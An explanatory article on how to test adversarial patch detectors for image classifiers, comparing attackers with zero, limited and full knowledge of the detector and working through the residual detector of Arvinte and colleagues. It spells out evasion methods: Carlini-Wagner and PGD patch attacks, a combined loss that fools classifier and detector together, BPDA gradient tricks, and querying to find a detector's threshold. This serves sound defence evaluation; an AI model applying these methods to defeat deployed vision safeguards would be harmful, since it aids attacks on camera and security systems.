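# Testing adversarial patch defences against attackers who know, partly know or do not know the detector

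## Patches, detectors and attackers who respond to a defence

An adversarial patch is a small, contiguous region of an image whose pixels an attacker sets to make a machine-learning model err, while the rest of the image stays unchanged. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) counts patches among the most practical threats to deployed vision systems because an attacker can print one as a sticker and fix it to an object in front of a camera. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (Sharma, Bian and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to work by Brown and colleagues in 2017, whose patches had to cover about 10% of the image to work reliably. The patches in *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) worked while covering about 2% of the image and none of the main object.

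Many defences against adversarial patches use a detector, which decides whether an input is under attack and raises an alarm if so. How well such a defence performs in a test depends heavily on what the attacker knows about the detector and how many patch positions the attacker may try. *Detecting Patch Adversarial Attacks with Image Residuals* (Arvinte, Tewfik and Vishwanath, 2020) is a useful example because it tests a detector for small colour images against attackers who know nothing about it, attackers who know everything, and several in between.

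### How an attacker chooses the pixels

An image classifier computes a score, called a logit, for each class. Z_i(x) denotes the logit of class i on image x. The classifier picks the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so the probabilities depend only on differences between logits. If the top class's logit exceeds the runner-up's by 3, the top class is about twenty times as probable as the runner-up, whatever the other logits are.

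To describe a patch, take a mask m, a grid the size of the image that holds 1 inside the patch and 0 everywhere else. If δ is the content of the patch, the patched image is

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The first term blanks out the patch region and the second fills it, so the patch replaces what was there instead of adding to it. Sliding the block of ones to another spot gives another placement. (Arvinte and colleagues use δ for the change to the image, x′ − x, which is zero outside the patch. The patched images are the same.)

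An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular wrong label chosen beforehand. Because targeted attacks are harder, a paper makes a stronger claim by showing that a targeted attack succeeds or that a defence stops untargeted ones. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that this is why papers proposing attacks tend to run targeted ones and papers proposing defences tend to run untargeted ones.

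Two methods for choosing the pixels recur throughout the work on detectors. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from the gradient of the classifier's loss, which gives for each pixel the direction of change that makes the classifier more wrong. The attacker moves every pixel a small step that way, pulls back any pixel that has strayed beyond the permitted range, and repeats. Restricted to a patch, one step is

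x^(t+1) = Π( x^t + α · m ⊙ sign(∇L(x^t, y)) )

Here L is the loss for the true label y, ∇ is its gradient with respect to the pixels, and α is the step size. Π pulls each pixel back to within ε of its original value and into the valid range from 0 to 1. The mask sets the step to zero for every pixel outside the patch. For example, suppose a pixel inside the patch starts at 0.40, with α = 0.02 and ε = 16/255 (about 0.063). If the gradient stays positive, the pixel rises to 0.42, 0.44 and 0.46, then stays at 0.463. With ε = 1, only the valid range limits the pixel, and the attack is called "unrestricted".

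In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) proposed that PGD is close to the best attack possible using only gradients. As evidence, they reported that PGD runs from 100,000 random starts around the same image ended at very similar loss values, without outliers. They tested small changes spread over the whole image, against a classifier on its own, so the result does not automatically apply to patches or detectors.

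The second method comes from Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, and reverses the problem. Instead of fixing how far the pixels may move and making the loss as large as possible, the attacker looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen target class t, by minimising

‖x′ − x‖² + c · f(x′), with f(x′) = max( M(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ )

where M(x′) is the largest logit among all classes other than t. As long as some other class leads, f is positive and the search pushes the target's logit up. Once the target leads by κ, f reaches its floor and there is nothing more to gain from it. With κ = 0 the image ends up just across the boundary, and with a larger κ the classifier is confidently wrong.

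The constant c balances the two terms. If it is too small, the label never changes, and if it is too large, the distance term has almost no effect. Carlini and Wagner found c by twenty rounds of binary search, each with 10,000 steps of a standard optimiser. They built f on logits instead of probabilities because, close to a clean image, the probability of a wrong class barely responds to changes in the image. For one probability-based loss, they measured an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ at the clean image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial one, so no single c suits both ends of the search. To keep pixels valid, they wrote each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any w, and optimised w. For a patch, the attacker does this only inside the mask. Dropping the distance term gives the unrestricted version.

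Two formulas for these attacks in the paper by Arvinte and colleagues cannot be right as printed. The PGD formula limits each step to ε, but the paper's text describes a limit on the accumulated change. The Carlini-Wagner formula puts the mask inside the tanh, which would turn every pixel outside the patch mid-grey.

### What a detector adds

An attacker facing a classifier with no detector only has to make it rank a wrong class first. With a detector, the same image must also raise no alarm. These two goals can conflict, because the pixels that best fool the classifier often look unlike anything in a photograph. *PatchZero* (2023) bases its patch defence on this observation, describing patches as highly textured and different in appearance from natural images.

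Defences differ in what happens after they detect a patch. Arvinte and colleagues envisage a human operator stepping in, for example someone monitoring security cameras. *Saliuitl* (2025) then locates the patch, paints over it and recovers the clean prediction. Sharma and colleagues distinguish "patch detection", which finds the patch, from "patch defence", which neutralises its effect.

Meeting the second condition produces false positives, which are clean inputs that set off the alarm. A detector that flags everything stops every attack, so a detection rate is meaningless without the false positive rate. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten published detectors. When two of them were moved from handwritten digits to the colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset, they caught 70% of attacks only at a false positive rate of 40%. If one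 input in a thousand were an attack, such a detector would raise about 570 false alarms for every attack it caught, and an operator would soon switch it off.

Attacks also differ in whether they take the detector into account. For a non-adaptive attack, the tester builds patches against the classifier alone, feeds them to the defended system and counts the alarms. For an adaptive attack, the tester designs the patches for that particular defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds the condition that the attack must come after the defence is completely specified. If the defender then changes something, the old attack no longer counts as adaptive and the tester has to design a new one.

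The two kinds of test can give very different results. One of the ten detectors was a second network trained to separate clean digits from attacked ones, and it caught 98% of attacks not designed to evade it. Carlini and Wagner then added the detector to the function their attack optimised. Every attack succeeded, and the changes to the image grew by only about 10%.

A non-adaptive test can therefore show that a detector is weak, but not that it is robust. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call passing such a test an "absolute bare-minimum" in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They also argue that running the newest published attack with its default settings is not enough, because its designers tuned it on earlier defences and it may work badly on a new one for reasons unrelated to security. Even an adaptive test can be too weak. Tramèr and colleagues defeated all thirteen defences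 they took from leading conferences, although nearly all had come with an adaptive evaluation. A common fault was that researchers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence, without working out what it would have to do to beat their own.

### The residual detector, step by step

Arvinte and colleagues' system works on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel colour images in ten classes such as trucks. They trained its classifier, a standard convolutional network called VGG-19, to 89.95% accuracy on clean test images. Because the classifier gets about one clean image in ten wrong without any attack, several of their tests start from correctly classified images only. The attacker may alter one rectangle covering up to 6.25% of the image, equivalent to 8 × 8 pixels.

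An incoming image x goes to the classifier, which computes its ten logits, and also to a denoising step g(x; σ). The denoiser is a wavelet method. It breaks the image down into patterns of different sizes and positions, shrinks the components that look like noise, and reassembles the rest into a smoother picture. The parameter σ is an estimate of how much noise there is, and a larger σ smooths more aggressively. They settled on 0.05 by trying values on held-out data. Subtracting the smooth version from the original leaves the residual:

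R(x) = x − g(x; σ)

In a clean photograph, the residual holds mostly edges and fine grain. Averaged over 200 test images, it was strongest around the middle of the frame, where the objects are. When the authors added an unrestricted PGD patch to the same images, the patch stood out sharply in the residual, even among the edges in the middle.

A small network then computes a single number, Y(x), from the residual, with a positive value meaning "attacked". The network has two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, and a penalty on large weights to keep it from memorising its training data. Arvinte and colleagues express the decision using a construction that Carlini and Wagner devised in 2017 for attacking detectors. They add an eleventh logit, equal to (1 + Y(x)) times the largest of the ten class logits, and raise the alarm if the eleventh is the largest. As long as the largest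 class logit is positive, this is the same as checking whether Y(x) is above zero.

If Y(x) raises no alarm, the system compares the two largest class logits and raises an alarm if they differ by less than a threshold, κ_det. Only an image that passes both checks receives a label.

The authors added the second check because they expected the first to miss very small patches. Such a patch, which could be a single pixel, leaves almost nothing in the residual. They hoped it would also be hard for so small a patch to make the classifier confident in its mistake, so that requiring confidence would catch what the residual misses. They took the idea from earlier work that used a classifier's confidence to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Their default for κ_det is 3, which corresponds to the twentyfold ratio of probabilities mentioned above. In some tests they set it to 0, which turns the check off,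 and in one they also tried higher values such as 8.

The check also raises false alarms on some clean images that are hard to classify, where the top two classes score almost the same, and the number of false alarms grows as κ_det increases. The check measures the same quantity that κ controls in the Carlini-Wagner attack, so an attacker who aims for a lead of 3 and achieves it passes a threshold of 3, even without knowing that the threshold exists. The check therefore mainly stops attacks that barely succeed.

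The detector network's training data came from 10% of the classifier's training images, which were held back and split into one part for training the network and one for choosing σ. The attacked examples were successful untargeted PGD patches with ε of 8/255 or 16/255, on rectangles with sides of 4 to 8 pixels at random positions. Validation used stronger patches, with ε = 64/255 and 100 steps. The clean examples included copies of the images with slight random noise on every pixel, which gave the network examples of fine grain that is not an attack. Because the training patches were weak, a test with strong ones measures whether the detector generalises to them.

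All those training patches targeted only the classifier, and none was designed to evade a residual check. The obvious way to try is with a smooth patch, which Arvinte and colleagues also anticipated. They argue that smoothness limits the attacker, because a patch without sharp detail has effectively fewer independent pixels to work with and should fool the classifier less often. That is plausible, but measuring how much less often requires experiments with attacks that take the detector into account.

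### What a test has to fix

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, states that attack success rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model. Carlini and colleagues divide a threat model into the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

An attack's success rate depends on how its goal is defined. Karmon and colleagues made patches for about a hundred combinations of image, target class and position near a corner. The same patches succeeded in 79% of cases when the classifier had to choose the target class with at least 90% confidence, 91% when the target class only had to rank first, and 98% when any class other than the original counted. If there is a detector, the attack must also make the classifier mislabel the image without raising an alarm on that same image.

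Capabilities cover what the attacker may change: the patch's size and shape, its pixel values and its position. Karmon and colleagues also made patches meant to work on any image, and tried them in the bottom right corner of 100 images they had not used before. Patches whose pixel values could leave the valid range made the target class the top choice in 89% of attempts, compared with 74.1% for patches restricted to valid values. Chiang and colleagues distinguish a weak attacker, who may use only the corners, from a stronger one, who may put the patch anywhere. In most of the tests on the residual detector the position is random, but the number of positions tried per image varies, which changes the attacker's chance of finding one that works.

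An attacker's knowledge of a detector can range from not suspecting that it exists to having its weights and thresholds. Arvinte and colleagues vary this knowledge across their tests. They give the attacker the full classifier in every test except a single-pixel attack, which needs only the classifier's output probabilities.

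## What it means for an attacker to know the detector

An attacker can know one thing about a detector without knowing another, so "the attacker knows the defence" is too vague to describe a test. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013), which is about software that recognises malicious PDF files, lists five kinds of knowledge. An attacker may know the features the software computes from a file, the type of learning algorithm, the trained model itself, some or all of the training data, or the software's output for files the attacker submits. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* adds knowledge of the random choices some defences make while running. An attacker might know the values chosen, or only their probabilities.

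For a patch detector, these lists reduce to seven items: the detector's existence, its type, its training method and data, its parameters, its threshold, its random choices, and whether the attacker can query it.

### The seven items in practice

An attacker who knows only that a detector exists has a reason to try something different, but little idea what. Knowing the detector's type helps more. For example, an attacker who knows that the detector of Arvinte and colleagues works on residuals has reason to try a smooth patch. An attacker who knows the training method and data can train a substitute detector. One who knows the parameters, which for this detector are the network's weights and the denoising strength σ, can calculate exactly how the real detector will respond to any patch.

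The threshold κ_det is a single number, and an attacker who can submit images may be able to work it out if they have the classifier's weights and can see whether the alarm goes off. The attacker takes 1,000 ordinary photographs, computes the gap between the two largest logits for each, sorts them by that gap and submits the middle one. The alarm goes off if the threshold is above that photograph's gap, so the attacker knows which half of the photographs to search next. Halving the range each time, the attacker needs about ten queries to place κ_det between two neighbouring photographs, plus some extra queries because the residual network occasionally raises a false alarm.

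The residual detector makes no random choices, so it always gives the same answer for the same image. *Fight Fire with Fire* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces a defence that can choose at random. It protects object detection models, which locate and name the objects in a scene. Wherever the model seems to have almost detected a person, the defence pastes in a small picture of something else, such as a zebra, and runs the model again. Feng, Li and colleagues optimised this picture, which they call a canary, so that the model recognises it in clean scenes but misses it when an adversarial patch is nearby. If the model misses the canary, the defence reports an attack. Because the defence can pick the animal and its position at random for each image, an attacker may know all the options but not which one the defence will use next.

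### The three standard attackers

Carlini and Wagner sorted attackers into three types when they examined ten detectors in 2017. The zero-knowledge attacker has the classifier and does not know that a detector exists. The perfect-knowledge (or full-knowledge) attacker also has the detector's parameters and tries to fool the classifier and the detector at once. The limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector is used and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. If the classifier and detector are separate models, this attacker still has the classifier, because the test is meant to measure how much security the detector adds.

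Carlini and Wagner credit all three types of attacker to the 2013 paper by Biggio and colleagues, but that paper defines only two, one with perfect knowledge and one with limited knowledge. Its system was a single classifier that labels files as malicious or legitimate, and an attacker unaware of that classifier would have no reason to disguise a file. The zero-knowledge attacker is only worth considering when there is a second model, because someone could then fool the first without knowing about the second.

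The limited-knowledge attacker of Biggio and colleagues knows the features and the type of classifier, and collects similar data to train a copy. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) distinguishes between limited-knowledge attackers who can query the classifier and those who cannot. Someone with an email account behind a spam filter can label the collected messages with the filter's decisions, so the copy also learns its mistakes. Without such access, the attacker has to use the true labels, which may give a poor copy unless the filter is very accurate. Carlini and Wagner's definition leaves out queries, although they can make a large difference for a detector.

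### The same label for different attackers

Many papers describe attackers as white-box, grey-box or black-box. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a white-box attacker as one who knows everything about the system, including any defences. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to query it. A grey-box attacker is anywhere in between.

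Papers on patch detectors often use these words differently. Arvinte and colleagues state that they follow Carlini and Wagner's taxonomy, yet they use "black-box" for an attacker who has the classifier's architecture and all its weights but is unaware of the detector. Carlini and Wagner call that attacker zero-knowledge and use "black-box" for one with limited knowledge. The same attacker would be grey-box under NIST's definitions. Arvinte and colleagues also describe an attacker who suspects there is a detector but knows nothing about it and cannot query it, and so tries every patch position. They class this attacker as black-box but call it "borderline gray-box".

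*X-Detect* (Hofman, Giloni and colleagues, 2023) tests a detector meant for smart shopping carts, where a thief might stick a patch on an expensive bottle of wine so that the cart registers a carton of milk. The paper defines five attackers. The white-box attacker has the full object detection model, and three others know progressively less about it. None of these four knows anything about the defence. The fifth, called adaptive, knows the detection technique and its parameters. So an attacker who has the weights of the attacked model but is unaware of the detector is "white-box" for Hofman and colleagues and "black-box" for Arvinte and colleagues. A reader who saw only these labels would think the shopping-cart test was much harder than the one by Arvinte and colleagues.

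The table compares what the attackers in these papers know about the detector. "Own copy" means the attacker can run the detector privately and doesn't need to query the real one.

| Attacker | Exists | Type | Training | Parameters | Threshold | Random choices | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge (Carlini and Wagner); "black-box" (Arvinte and colleagues); "white-box" (Hofman and colleagues) | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |
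| "Borderline grey-box" (Arvinte and colleagues) | suspected | no | no | no | no | none made | no |
| Limited-knowledge (Carlini and Wagner) | yes | yes | method, not exact data | no | no | no | not specified |
| "Grey-box" (Arvinte and colleagues) | yes | not specified | data, with the detector's labels for them | no | not specified | none made | not after training |
| Full-knowledge (Carlini and Wagner) | yes | yes | not needed | yes | yes | probabilities only | own copy |
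| "White-box" (Arvinte and colleagues) | yes | yes | not needed | yes | yes | none made | own copy |
| Adaptive (Hofman and colleagues) | yes | yes | not needed | yes | none used | not specified | own copy |
| Defence-aware (Feng and colleagues) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | options only | own copy |

The two limited-knowledge attackers in the table know different things. Arvinte and colleagues give theirs the exact data used to train the detector and the detector's verdict on each training image, which Carlini and Wagner withhold. But Arvinte and colleagues' substitute detector has four convolutional layers, while the real one has two, so their test does not use full knowledge of the design.

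### The order of the three tests

Extra knowledge never takes an option away. An attacker who has the detector's weights can ignore them and run the attack that an unaware attacker would have run. If S stands for the highest success rate possible in each setting, then

S_zero ≤ S_limited ≤ S_full

Carlini and Wagner use this ordering to decide which tests are worth running. If zero-knowledge attacks succeed, the other attackers can use the same ones. If the full-knowledge attack fails, an attacker who knows less will also fail. The limited-knowledge test is therefore informative only if the zero-knowledge attack failed and the full-knowledge attack succeeded. When results are success rates rather than pass or fail, the limited-knowledge rate has to lie between the other two. Testing it adds little if those rates are 60% and 65%, but much more if they are 2% and 95%.

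The residual detector fits this pattern. In the zero-knowledge test with unrestricted Carlini-Wagner patches, 46.3% of attempts fooled the classifier, and the detector's accuracy on these attacks was 98.55%. If that accuracy is the share of successful patches that raised an alarm, about 0.7% of attempts fooled the classifier unnoticed. The same figure was 32.05% for the full-knowledge attacker. The limited-knowledge attacker fell in between, with 15.22% of patches fooling the real system, but this figure may count only patches that had already fooled the substitute. If so, the success rate per attempt was lower.

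Arvinte and colleagues write that the full-knowledge attacker has a lower average success rate than the unaware one, but the two rates measure different things. The unaware attacker's 46.3% counts successes whether or not the patch set off the alarm, while the full-knowledge attacker's 32.05% counts only patches that avoided it. The lower rate therefore does not contradict the ordering.

The ordering by knowledge applies only if the attackers' goals and capabilities are the same, and they differed in another pair of the paper's results. In 92% of images, the attacker who only suspected a detector found at least one position where a patch escaped detection. The full-knowledge attacker with unrestricted patches did so in 87.8%. However, the less informed attacker could try every position and needed only to cause any wrong label, whereas the other tried 40 positions and had to produce a particular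 label.

The rule that attackers with less knowledge can do no better than those with more applies to the best possible attack in each setting, whereas an experiment measures only the attack that was run. Carlini and Wagner encountered this problem when they tested a detector that runs the classifier many times, switching off random parts of the network, and raises the alarm if the answers vary too much. It caught 75% of zero-knowledge attacks on handwritten digits and 95% on CIFAR-10. For their first full-knowledge attack, they combined the classifier and detector into a single function, which had worked against other detectors, but the defence still caught 60% of the results. Had they stopped there, they would have concluded from the rule that attackers with less knowledge could not succeed more than 40% of the time either. They found that the combined function worked badly with their optimiser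 and replaced it, and the new attack succeeded 98% of the time.

A tester can use the ordering to check the attacks. Carlini and colleagues recommend verifying that the adaptive attack does better than every other attack, and that attacks transferred from a substitute do worse than full-knowledge ones. They advise comparing results image by image as well as on average. If a transferred patch works on an image where the full-knowledge attack failed, the full-knowledge attack was too weak, because its attacker could have used the same patch. They also consider it strong evidence of gradient masking if an attack that does not use gradients beats one that does. Gradient masking means that the defence makes the gradients a poor guide for the search without eliminating the adversarial images.

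When Feng and colleagues always placed a giraffe canary to the left of the suspicious spot, adaptive patches got past the defence in 338 of 488 images. When the defence chose at random between three animals and two sides, adaptive patches got past it in none of them. Yet an attacker could reuse the patches made for the left-hand giraffe. In images that need only one canary, the defence would pick that giraffe one time in six, and about one patch in nine should get through. The reported zero suggests either that Feng and colleagues counted only patches that beat all six combinations, or that their attack on the random version was weaker than reusing the earlier patches.

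### Whether the test attacker should know everything

Carlini and colleagues argue for assuming full knowledge, based on Kerckhoffs' principle, a widely accepted security rule from 1883 that a system should remain secure even when the attacker knows how it works. They consider it unreasonable to assume that a defence's algorithm will stay secret, even if the attacker has no direct access to the system. Feng and colleagues make a similar assumption because attackers can often reconstruct a defence by reverse engineering. Attackers don't need to reverse engineer the residual detector, because Arvinte and colleagues published their source code. Anyone who deploys it can hope to hide the trained weights and settings, but not the method.

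Kerckhoffs' principle allows small secrets, such as the key of a cipher. Carlini and colleagues require that the defender can easily replace the secret if it leaks, and that an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Fresh random choices for each input meet both conditions. A fixed random vector added to the network's output fails the second, because the attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

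A detector's weights probably do not meet these conditions. Retraining a small network takes little compute, but new weights help only if old attacks fail against them. Carlini and Wagner split a set of digit images in half and trained one defended network on each half. Attacks built on one network succeeded against the other 98% of the time, so replacing the weights would have stopped very few of them.

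Another argument for testing with full knowledge is that the results also cover weaker attackers, whereas a limited-knowledge test gives little evidence about stronger ones. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of malware detection on Android phones, treats the full-knowledge attack as an upper bound on the damage while granting that an attacker is unlikely to obtain a trained model's parameters. Carlini and colleagues point out that researchers also use attacks to find rare failures, even when they are not concerned with an attacker. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure that occurs once in a billion inputs, but a determined search with full knowledge might find it.

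In their 2019 paper, Carlini and his co-authors see no justification for the zero-knowledge setting, in which the attacker does not know about the detector. Carlini and Wagner had included it in earlier work only to show that some detectors failed even there. They regret not having made this explicit, and the 2019 paper discourages others from citing that work in support of zero-knowledge tests. Three of the six kinds of attack in Arvinte and colleagues' 2020 paper are zero-knowledge attacks.

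The best-known case against assuming full knowledge is "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", by Apruzzese and colleagues. They worked with people from industry and could not identify a single real attacker who had used gradients, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies this argument to network intrusion detection systems. Outsiders cannot see the gradients of these models, and operators do not design the systems for outsiders to query. The practical attacks are simple blind changes to the traffic, so most defences against gradient attacks take a lot of resources and bring little benefit. NIST also describes black-box attacks as the most practical kind and says white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions.

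It is unclear how far this applies to patches. Features of network traffic depend on one another and have to describe a working connection, whereas a patch attacker can set every pixel in the patch freely. The lack of known cases is also weak evidence, because a successful attacker has good reason to keep the method secret.

Whether attackers compute gradients is a separate question from how much they know. An attacker without the real weights can still compute gradients on a substitute model, and one who has the weights may prefer trial and error. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) accepts that a real attacker might try random changes and keep the best, but expects this to resemble its own gradient attack with the gradient step replaced by random selection. The paper does not test this assumption, and random selection may need many more attempts.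 Still, an attacker who never computes a gradient may be a threat. Trying every position, which required no knowledge of the detector, compromised 92% of images.

A limited-knowledge test is more credible if the tester does not choose the limits to suit the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* proposes that any convincing threat model should at least give the attacker the architecture, the training algorithm and the ability to query. The grey-box attacker of Arvinte and colleagues has the exact training data but does not meet this minimum, because it cannot query the finished detector. The 15.22% they report is therefore probably too low for a system whose alarms an attacker can observe.

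Biggio and colleagues recommend testing at several levels of knowledge, so that a designer can see how performance declines as the attacker learns more and choose between systems on that basis. This is useful where every candidate fails against an attacker with full knowledge but some fail much less against an outsider. The difference between a detector's results against these two attackers is an estimate of how much protection comes from secrecy. For the residual detector, the difference is about 17 percentage points, which a defender would lose if the weights leaked.

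## Full-knowledge tests: attacking the classifier and the detector together

An attacker with full knowledge of the classifier and the detector still has to search for a patch that beats both. Gradient attacks search by raising or lowering a single number, so that number must reflect both the classifier's label and the detector's alarm.

### One function for both decisions

Carlini and Wagner solved this by treating the alarm as one more class. Suppose the classifier has N classes with logits Z_1 to Z_N, and the detector outputs a number Y that is positive for "attacked". The attacker wants a list of scores whose largest entry is always the system's decision. The class logits can stay as they are. The extra entry has to exceed all of them when Y is positive and fall below the largest when Y is negative, so it should equal the largest class logit plus something with the same sign as Y. Carlini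 and Wagner added Y times the largest logit:

G_i = Z_i for the N classes, and G_(N+1) = max_j Z_j + Y · max_j Z_j = (1 + Y) · max_j Z_j

If Z = (5, 2, 1) and Y = 0.4, the extra logit is 1.4 × 5 = 7, which is the largest of the four, so the system raises an alarm. If Y = −0.4, the extra logit is 0.6 × 5 = 3, so the system accepts the image as class 1.

The attacker can now run the Carlini-Wagner attack on G as if it were an ordinary classifier. The loss becomes

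f(x′) = max( max_(i≠t) G_i(x′) − G_t(x′), −κ )

where i runs over the alarm as well as the other classes. With class 1 as the target, the loss is 7 − 5 = 2 in the first case and 3 − 5 = −2 in the second. With κ = 0 the second image is good enough. With κ = 3 the attack continues until Y reaches −0.6 and the extra logit drops to 2. The target then leads every other class by at least 3 as well, which is what the confidence check of the residual detector requires, so a single setting of κ can deal with both of its checks.

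The construction works only if the largest class logit is positive, a condition Carlini and Wagner do not mention. With Z = (−1, −2, −5) and Y = 0.4, the extra logit is −1.4, which is below −1, so the combined classifier treats the image as clean although the detector flagged it. With Y = −0.4, the extra logit is −0.6, and an image the detector considered clean is classified as adversarial. Training does not rule out negative logits, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. An attacker can avoid the problem by adding the same large constant to every class logit before computing G.

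If a detector checks Y directly, a negative logit only misleads the attacker's search. But the system of Arvinte and colleagues uses this formula to make its decision, so a patch that pushed all ten class logits below zero while keeping a gap of 3 between the top two would reverse the residual network's output. It is unknown whether any patch can do this, and the defender can rule it out by checking the sign of Y instead of using the formula.

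Carlini and Wagner chose this form to keep the size of the gradient fairly steady, so that a single value of the constant c works throughout the search. They built their loss on logits instead of probabilities for the same reason. G uses Y directly and is close to linear in it. If the attacker instead converted Y into a probability with the standard sigmoid function, the slope of that function would fall from 0.25 at Y = 0 to about 0.00005 at Y = 10, and the search would barely move whenever the detector was confident. Multiplying by the largest logit also puts the detector on the classifier's scale. When that logit is 5, raising Y by 1 raises the alarm's score by 5.

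### The results on ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner first attacked two detectors this way, one by Grosse and colleagues and one by Gong and colleagues. Both learn to recognise attacked images from examples. Grosse and colleagues retrain the classifier with an additional class for attacked images, so it already has the extra logit and the ordinary attack applies. Gong and colleagues train a separate network, so the attack needs the combined function.

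On handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, both attacks succeeded every time. Carlini and Wagner measured how much the attacker had to change each image by its distortion, the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. The mean distortion was 2.05 without a defence, 2.26 against Grosse's detector and 2.31 against Gong's. Spread evenly over a digit's 784 pixels, this is about 0.07 per pixel without a defence and 0.08 with either detector, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the detectors increased the mean distortion by less than 5%.

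The same function defeated a detector by Metzen and colleagues that reads the classifier's internal layers. The mean distortion on CIFAR-10 rose by 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, but the altered images still looked the same as the originals.

Carlini and Wagner concluded that five of the ten detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Detectors that used another neural network to spot attacks were the least effective. One of the better ones estimated how typical the classifier's internal activations were for the class it predicted. Carlini and Wagner attacked it in two stages, first fooling the classifier and then adjusting the result until it passed the detector, which let them use a different c for each stage. The mean distortion on digits rose to 3.81, enough for people to begin to notice. The detector that switches off random parts of the network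 raised the mean distortion to 3.68 on digits and increased it about fivefold on CIFAR-10. It was the only one of the ten they did not consider completely broken.

We can learn little about patches from these distortions, because an attacker using an unrestricted patch is limited by its area, not by how visible the change is. A 6 × 6 patch covers 36 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, and possibly no setting of those pixels fools both the classifier and the detector. Even a perfect patch attack may therefore succeed less than 100% of the time, which makes it harder to tell a good defence from a bad attack.

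### When a step has no useful gradient

To find out how a pixel affects the output, the attacker runs the system forwards and then works backwards, multiplying the derivatives of the steps in between. If any one of those derivatives is zero or undefined, so is the product. For example, if a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth, 0.42 and 0.43 both become 0.4. The derivative of the rounding step is zero, so the gradient is zero too, as if changing the pixel had no effect.

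*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* gets around this by running the step exactly in the forward pass and treating it as a simpler function in the backward pass. If a preprocessing step g leaves images almost unchanged, the natural simpler function is the identity, which has a derivative of 1. The approximation is then

∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at the point g(x)

This is the straight-through gradient, an idea from earlier work on training neural networks. In the rounding example, the attacker computes the classifier's gradient at 0.4 and applies it to the original pixel. If the gradient points upwards and each step is 0.02, the pixel reaches 0.46 after two steps. It then rounds to 0.5, which changes the classifier's input.

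The general version, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), can use any differentiable function that resembles the step. One defence in the paper replaced each pixel with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became six ones and four zeros. The identity can't stand in for this step because the output has a different shape from the input, so the attack replaced the sudden switches with gradual ramps. The defence designers' own attack left the classifier 50% accurate. BPDA reduced accuracy to 1% while changing pixels by half as much.

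The exact forward pass is essential. When the approximation replaced the real step in both directions, the attack became many times weaker against one defence and useless against another. An exact forward pass also ensures that every reported success is genuine, although a bad approximation in the backward pass can make the attack miss adversarial patches.

In the same paper, identity approximations defeated defences that clean up images by compressing them as JPEGs or rounding their colours. Combined with averaging over the defence's random choices, they also defeated a method that drops pixels and fills them in smoothly. Even with the strongest of these defences, the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. But against Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with the closest one that a generative model can produce, BPDA succeeded only 45% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues warn that BPDA is not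 a general method for arbitrary functions and works only on those that are already almost differentiable.

If no good stand-in exists, the attacker can sample the system's behaviour at many points around the image. Tramèr and colleagues used this approach against a network designed so that tiny changes to the image made its output jump. At each step, they averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image. The designers had claimed that their best version kept 50% accuracy under attack, but this attack reduced its accuracy to 0.16%.

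### The attack on the residual detector

The wavelet denoiser g is the problematic step in the system of Arvinte and colleagues. An attacker can treat the denoiser as the identity in the backward pass when a defence classifies the denoised image, but this does not work here because the detector network takes the residual R(x) = x − g(x) as input. If the derivative of g is set to 1, the derivative of the residual is 1 − 1 = 0, and the attacker gets no information about the detector.

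Arvinte and colleagues instead apply the identity to the whole residual. They compute R exactly in the forward pass and set its derivative to 1 in the backward pass, which is equivalent to assuming that the denoised image does not change with the patch. The detector network's gradient with respect to the residual then passes unchanged to the pixels, where the attack combines it with the classifier's gradient.

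Denoising takes much of the computing time, so they do it only every fifth iteration and report that this does not hinder the search. If the four iterations in between reuse the last denoised image, the derivative of 1 is exact for them, because x minus a fixed image has a derivative of 1. Each iteration moves the patch towards a residual that the detector accepts.

The unrestricted attack runs for 10,000 iterations, so it needs about 2,000 denoising steps instead of 10,000. The restricted version, which also tries to keep the change small, uses seven rounds of binary search with 2,000 iterations each. The restricted attacker who does not know about the detector gets 10,000 iterations per round, five times as many as the full-knowledge attacker, who has a harder problem.

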